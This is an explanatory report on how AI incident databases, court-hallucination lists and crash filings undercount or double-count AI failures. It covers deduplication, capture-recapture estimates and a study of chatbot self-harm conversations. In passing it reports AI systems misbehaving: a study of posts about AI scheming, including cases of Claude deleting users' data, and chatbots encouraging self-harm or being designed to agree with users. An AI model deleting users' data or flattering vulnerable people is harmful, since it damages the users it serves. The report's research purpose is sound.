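Less careful lists simply assume the AI. Axis Intelligence's LLM Production Incident Tracker, a 2026 list of language-model failures in real use, had 48 entries in early December. One of them is *State v. Smith*, in which the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a brief. The lawyer denied using generative AI to write that section, and the court did not determine where the citations came from. As Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out, the tracker's entry accurately reported the denial and still listed generative AI as the system involved. (All of these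 lists record events in real use, unlike trackers of test results such as Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker of December 2026, which measures how models behave in scenarios that testers have designed.)

Court lists miss everything that never reaches a written, accessible decision, which is a bigger problem than doubtful entries. If a lawyer spots a fake case and withdraws it, or the parties settle first, there may be nothing to find. Charlotin told Robert that his US coverage is particularly strong because American court information is easier to get. In April 2026 about 800 of his roughly 1,300 cases came from US courts, according to heise online's *AI hallucinations in court*. That share reflects access to records as much as the conduct of American lawyers. Lee thinks his entries for Britain may be only a small part of the total because many lower-court rulings go unpublished, according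 to the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, in *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026).

A list's scope also affects its count. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn interviews with a mother into a "tear-jerking" victim statement. This was a serious misuse of AI, but a list limited to invented citations would exclude it.

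Charlotin's recent figures are falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools, and he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

He may be right, but delays could account for some of the fall. The list had 712 decisions in late December 2025, and the 2026 figures add up to 1,390. That makes about 2,100, yet the database held 2,334. If the quarterly figures go by date of decision, most of the other 230 or so must be older decisions that he found later. He has had the least time to find decisions from the latest quarters, so the third-quarter figure in particular could still rise.

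### Lawsuits, crashes and deepfakes

George Washington University's law school hosts the Database of AI Litigation, which covers a much wider range of disputes, from biased hiring software to crashes involving self-driving cars. Its maintainers add lawsuits from the first complaint onwards, whether or not a judge ever publishes an opinion, so it includes cases that settle early, which Charlotin's rule would exclude. However, many entries therefore rest on one side's allegations. The database also overrepresents people who know that an algorithm affected them and can afford to sue. A rejected job applicant, for example, may never find out that software made the decision.

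Crash reports avoid much of this selection because companies must file them. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which automated driving or advanced driver assistance was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The rule sets out in advance which crashes must be reported, so a minor collision in a car park can qualify even if it never makes the news.

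The crash reports that companies send to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, are not a complete or neutral record. Some cars automatically send crash data to the manufacturer, while other manufacturers may hear of a crash only if a customer complains, so a company with better-connected cars can look worse. Several companies may report the same crash. NHTSA relaxed some reporting requirements in 2025, which makes it harder to compare earlier and later totals. Companies can also leave things out. The robotaxi firm Cruise agreed in 2024 to pay a $1.5 million penalty for failing to tell NHTSA that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. Companies face no such penalty for failing to report incidents to AIAAIC.

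*The AI incident disclosure shadow*, which matches AI incidents to companies' US securities filings, cites evidence from other safety-critical fields that recorded incident rates can depend heavily on reporting incentives and on whether people can report confidentially or without punishment. A higher count may therefore reflect a better reporting system.

Walker, Schiff and Schiff introduced the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database in 2024 as a collection of politically significant fake images and videos, material that no court or regulator collects. Researchers label the entries using categories from political science and the study of misinformation. The database also includes "cheapfakes", which people make with ordinary editing, so not every entry involves AI. The main difficulty is that researchers can log a fake only after someone has noticed it and recognised it as false, which favours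 fakes of famous people and widely shared posts over convincing fakes in private chat groups. It is unclear how many entries this database or the litigation database now holds, or how regularly their maintainers update them.

Social media can also reveal failures that few newspapers would report, such as a wrong line in a patient's notes. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* examined Reddit discussions of AI scribes, which write up doctors' notes from conversations with patients. The researchers found 2,267 passages describing problems in 162 threads, nearly half of them in a forum for family doctors. One person can describe the same failure several times, so the number of passages is not a count of incidents. Outsiders also have no medical records to check the descriptions against.

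## Where the lists overlap and what news reports leave out

Researchers who combine lists to get more cases may count the same event two or three times. The MIT tracker and the AIID overlap completely, so combining them adds labels but no incidents. AIAAIC, the AIID and the OECD AIM partially overlap because they draw on much of the same news, though Paeth and colleagues note that the three use different indexing methods. A single list can also contain the same event twice, for example when a lawsuit brings an old story back into the news.

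The AIID, AIAAIC and AIM lists all include a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. When Popchanovska and colleagues pooled 1,200 entries from the AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from AIM, they kept duplicates across the lists, so their total of 9,705 includes this case three times. The duplicates have little effect on their study, which classifies responses to incidents and gives separate percentages for each list. But the number of separate AI failures is lower than 9,705.

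### How much the lists share

Nobody seems to have published a figure for the overlap between any two of these lists. The closest work is *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which combined the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM lists as they stood in early September 2026 and merged the duplicates. That left 9,001 incidents since 2016, with 2,872 from the AIID and AIAAIC together and another 6,129 from AIM.

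As a very rough estimate, the AIID and AIAAIC may have 200 to 700 incidents in common. The AIID had about 1,600 incidents at the time and AIAAIC probably had 1,500 to 2,000 entries, which adds up to 3,100 to 3,600, but only 2,872 remained after merging. The range is wide mainly because AIAAIC's size is uncertain. Some of the reduction could also come from removing repeats within one list or leaving out events before 2016.

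Deduplication, or finding entries about the same event and counting them once, takes a lot of judgement. Allmendinger and colleagues first joined records that shared an AIID number or a link to the same article. They then looked for records with similar wording dated within 45 days of each other, and had a language model decide which ones described the same event. They told the model to keep records apart when unsure, because they preferred leaving a duplicate to losing an incident through a wrong match. Their total of 9,001 therefore probably still contains some duplicates.

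*Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected posts about AI systems misbehaving, used software that could wrongly merge separate cases of Claude deleting users' data because the product and the action were the same. If post A resembled B and B resembled C, the software also treated all three as one incident, even if A and C were unrelated. The researchers therefore read every group of three or more posts themselves.

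Other researchers match the underlying articles. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that links each new AIID report to related incidents already in the database. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) combines about 5,000 AIID reports and over 4,500 AIAAIC reports with a much larger multilingual news collection. For each article, its software retrieves the 150 most similar by full text and the 150 most similar by a structured summary of the event, then predicts which pairs describe the same incident. It excludes articles that lack a specific actor, AI system and type of event, or that give neither a time nor a place. This should remove most general commentary but may also remove real incidents that journalists described vaguely.

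### Estimating what every list missed

Under the right conditions, the overlap between two lists can also show how many events both of them missed. The method is called capture-recapture, and its simplest formula is:

N = n₁n₂/m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of events on each list, m is the number on both, and N is the estimated total. The formula assumes that the lists are independent, so that being on one doesn't make an event more likely to be on the other.

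Suppose 1,000 harmful events occur. One list records 200 of them at random, and another records 150 at random. On average, 30 events will appear on both lists, so the formula gives 200 × 150/30 = 1,000, the true total.

Now suppose that only 300 of the 1,000 events reach the news, and both lists draw only on the news. Lists of the same size will share about 100 events, and the formula gives 200 × 150/100 = 300. This is the number of events in the news, and it leaves out the other 700. AIAAIC, the AIID and AIM are much closer to this second situation, so the simple formula would probably give far too low a total.

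Poor matching has the opposite effect. If a researcher recognised only 50 of the 100 shared events, the estimate would double to 600. A plausible total could therefore result from two large errors that partly cancel out.

Researchers in other fields use more flexible methods. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) allows for dependence between lists and for people who are harder to find than others. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems to estimate how many deadly incidents none of them recorded. No comparable estimate for AI incidents appears to exist. A good one would probably need a source that doesn't rely on journalists, such as crash filings or court records, and would then be limited to the kinds of harm that source covers.

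### Six stages between a harm and a list

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an event must pass before a public database includes it. They contrast a US chatbot whose shocking output goes viral with a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language. The table shows how the two might fare.

| Stage | What must happen | Viral chatbot failure | Credit model |
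|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can notice the harm | The user sees the output at once | Each applicant sees only a refusal |
| Attribution | Someone recognises that AI was involved | Obvious | Applicants may not know that a model scored them |
| Recording | Someone makes a record that survives | Screenshots | At best, data in the lender's files |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | Posts spread and the company issues a statement | Nobody can afford to sue and no journalist hears of it |
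| Capture | The database picks up the report | Easy, with many English-language articles | There is no report to pick up |
| Scope | The event fits the database's definition | Usually | It might fit, but no editor ever sees it |

Losses multiply across the six stages. If an event had a 90% chance of passing each stage, it would have a 53% chance of passing all six. At 50% per stage, the chance would be below 2%. The 90% and 50% rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Better searching cannot recover an event that dropped out early, which limits studies of harm to workers and disabled people as much as the general lists.

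Even a story that reaches the news may not reach the AIID. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the AIID's 5,866 submissions, or 84%. In *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), Richards, Benn and Zilka found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, and that the most active were current or former AIID editors. They also found that almost all the media reports were in English. Seven incidents concerned police use of ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound recordings. They suspect this number partly reflects the interests of a small team of editors.

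The number of reports per incident is no better as a measure of public attention. Richards and colleagues heard from one prolific submitter who stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or time ran out.

News coverage also gives a skewed picture of what happens after an incident. Popchanovska and colleagues point out that lawsuits and fines make the news far more often than a company's internal repairs. Explicit denials and other avoidance made up only about 1% of the responses they labelled, but news outlets rarely report a company's silence.

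### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues used one case to show how much these problems can distort a count. They compared how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in conversations with US users seeking support in 2024 and in 2025.

The researchers found eight matching entries in AIM for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Many were duplicates or composite narratives, which describe a trend or a warning rather than a single event. Removing both left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

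AIM's method of grouping articles explains part of the difference. AIM takes clusters of articles from a news platform and processes them in a rolling four-day window, so articles about one event that appear more than four days apart can become separate incidents. This may work for a minor car crash that the press covers for a day or two, but a suicide linked to a chatbot can return to the news months later when the family sues, and again when the company responds or settles. Mengesha and colleagues don't say how many of the removed entries were duplicates and how many were composite narratives, so the effect of the window alone is unknown.

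The AIID had a different problem, which was that not all its matches were individual cases. It had two matches for 2024, both individual suicides, and 12 for 2025, of which six were individual cases, three were safety tests and three were composite narratives. The researchers' software also estimated how many instances of harm each entry described, and its total for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of that total came from two composite narratives, one about harmful chatbot personas on several platforms and the other about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

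The OpenAI entry is a doubtful addition to a count of harm, because a user can show signs of suicidal thinking and still get a good answer. The number of such users is closer to a measure of exposure, meaning the number of conversations in which the harm could have occurred.

### Adjusting for use

Chatbot use grew quickly between 2024 and 2025, so the number of bad conversations could rise even if each conversation became safer. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimated both harm and exposure, in three steps:

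1. They estimated weekly US users of all the main chatbots from ChatGPT's user numbers, its US share and its share of web traffic. The result rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week. OpenAI had published that figure for ChatGPT in October 2025.
3. They assumed that 60% of relevant conversations went badly until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They inferred these percentages from OpenAI's comparisons of its own models.

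| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | about 33% |

On these estimates, harmful conversations rose by two-thirds while the rate of harm fell by almost half. Mengesha and colleagues call this trajectory "mitigating," meaning that exposure is growing but harm per exposure is falling. The trend would have looked much more alarming from AIM's raw count.

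However, the fall in the rate depends almost entirely on results OpenAI reported for its own models. The yearly rate is an average of the percentages in step 3, weighted by use. It is 60% for 2024 because the researchers assumed 60% all year, and it falls in 2025 because OpenAI reported that its newer models did better. The researchers then applied those results to every other chatbot, including companion apps that are popular with teenagers and designed to agree with their users. OpenAI also tested its models on "challenging" conversations, so 60% may be too high for typical ones.

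Yearly totals also don't show that the weekly number of harmful conversations returned roughly to its starting level. The same assumptions give about 31,000 a week in January 2024 and 29,000 in December 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period.

To express their uncertainty, they ran a simulation, which put 58.6% of the weight on "mitigating", 31.6% on "unclassifiable" and 9.8% on "escalating". They assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two either way and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, and they describe these choices as rough. The 58.6% depends on these choices, so it is not a measured probability that chatbots became safer.

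### The case for using news anyway

Mengesha and colleagues still defend news-based lists. They argue that so many harms go unreported that even a list with some duplicates probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. The individual self-harm cases do provide a lower bound, but there are too few of them to show much about the size of a problem that Mengesha and colleagues put at 4 million conversations. The AIID's figure of 10,014 is not clearly a reasonable lower bound, because it depends on how software interpreted general statements.

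Their other arguments are stronger. News-based lists cover many kinds of harm, while more representative sources, such as crash filings, exist for only a few. News articles also describe how a harm happened, which helps researchers decide what to measure.

Richards and colleagues accept that news reports rarely contain enough technical detail for engineers to learn from, but argue that they are still good evidence of how people respond to AI failures. For example, after students at a New Jersey high school circulated AI-generated nude images of classmates, the AIID collected reports of what parents, the school, the police and legislators did next. This evidence is fairly limited, though. Only 48 of the 962 incidents they studied had a report tagged as a response, and 97% of the tagged reports did not meet the AIID's definition, which requires an official response from the developer or the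 organisation using the system.

### Shared formats and legal duties

Some of these problems would shrink if the lists recorded events in the same way. Agarwal and Nene recommend standardising incident reports, and *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes a common format for one sector. Common fields would make entries easier to compare, although people can still apply the same label differently, as the MIT pilot found. A shared number for each event would do more to prevent double counting than common fields alone, which would not be enough. Allmendinger and colleagues could already join some records that shared an AIID number.

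Legal duties to report could add events that would otherwise go unreported, which no format can do, but none of the current duties requires publication. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report to the EU AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has to combine the two sets of reports, and that the law's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. The laws in California and New York apply to only a few developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control.

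Providers probably won't file many incident reports in the EU until the duties for high-risk systems apply, since the reporting duty depends on a system counting as high-risk. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

US securities law requires listed companies to tell investors, in public filings, about risks that could matter financially. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the companies' filings from before and after. In half of the cases, the company never disclosed that type of risk. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases, or 1.7%. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger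 and colleagues think this is most likely because these harms rarely cost the company money. A lender whose credit model wrongly rejected applicants without anyone noticing might also have little to tell its investors.
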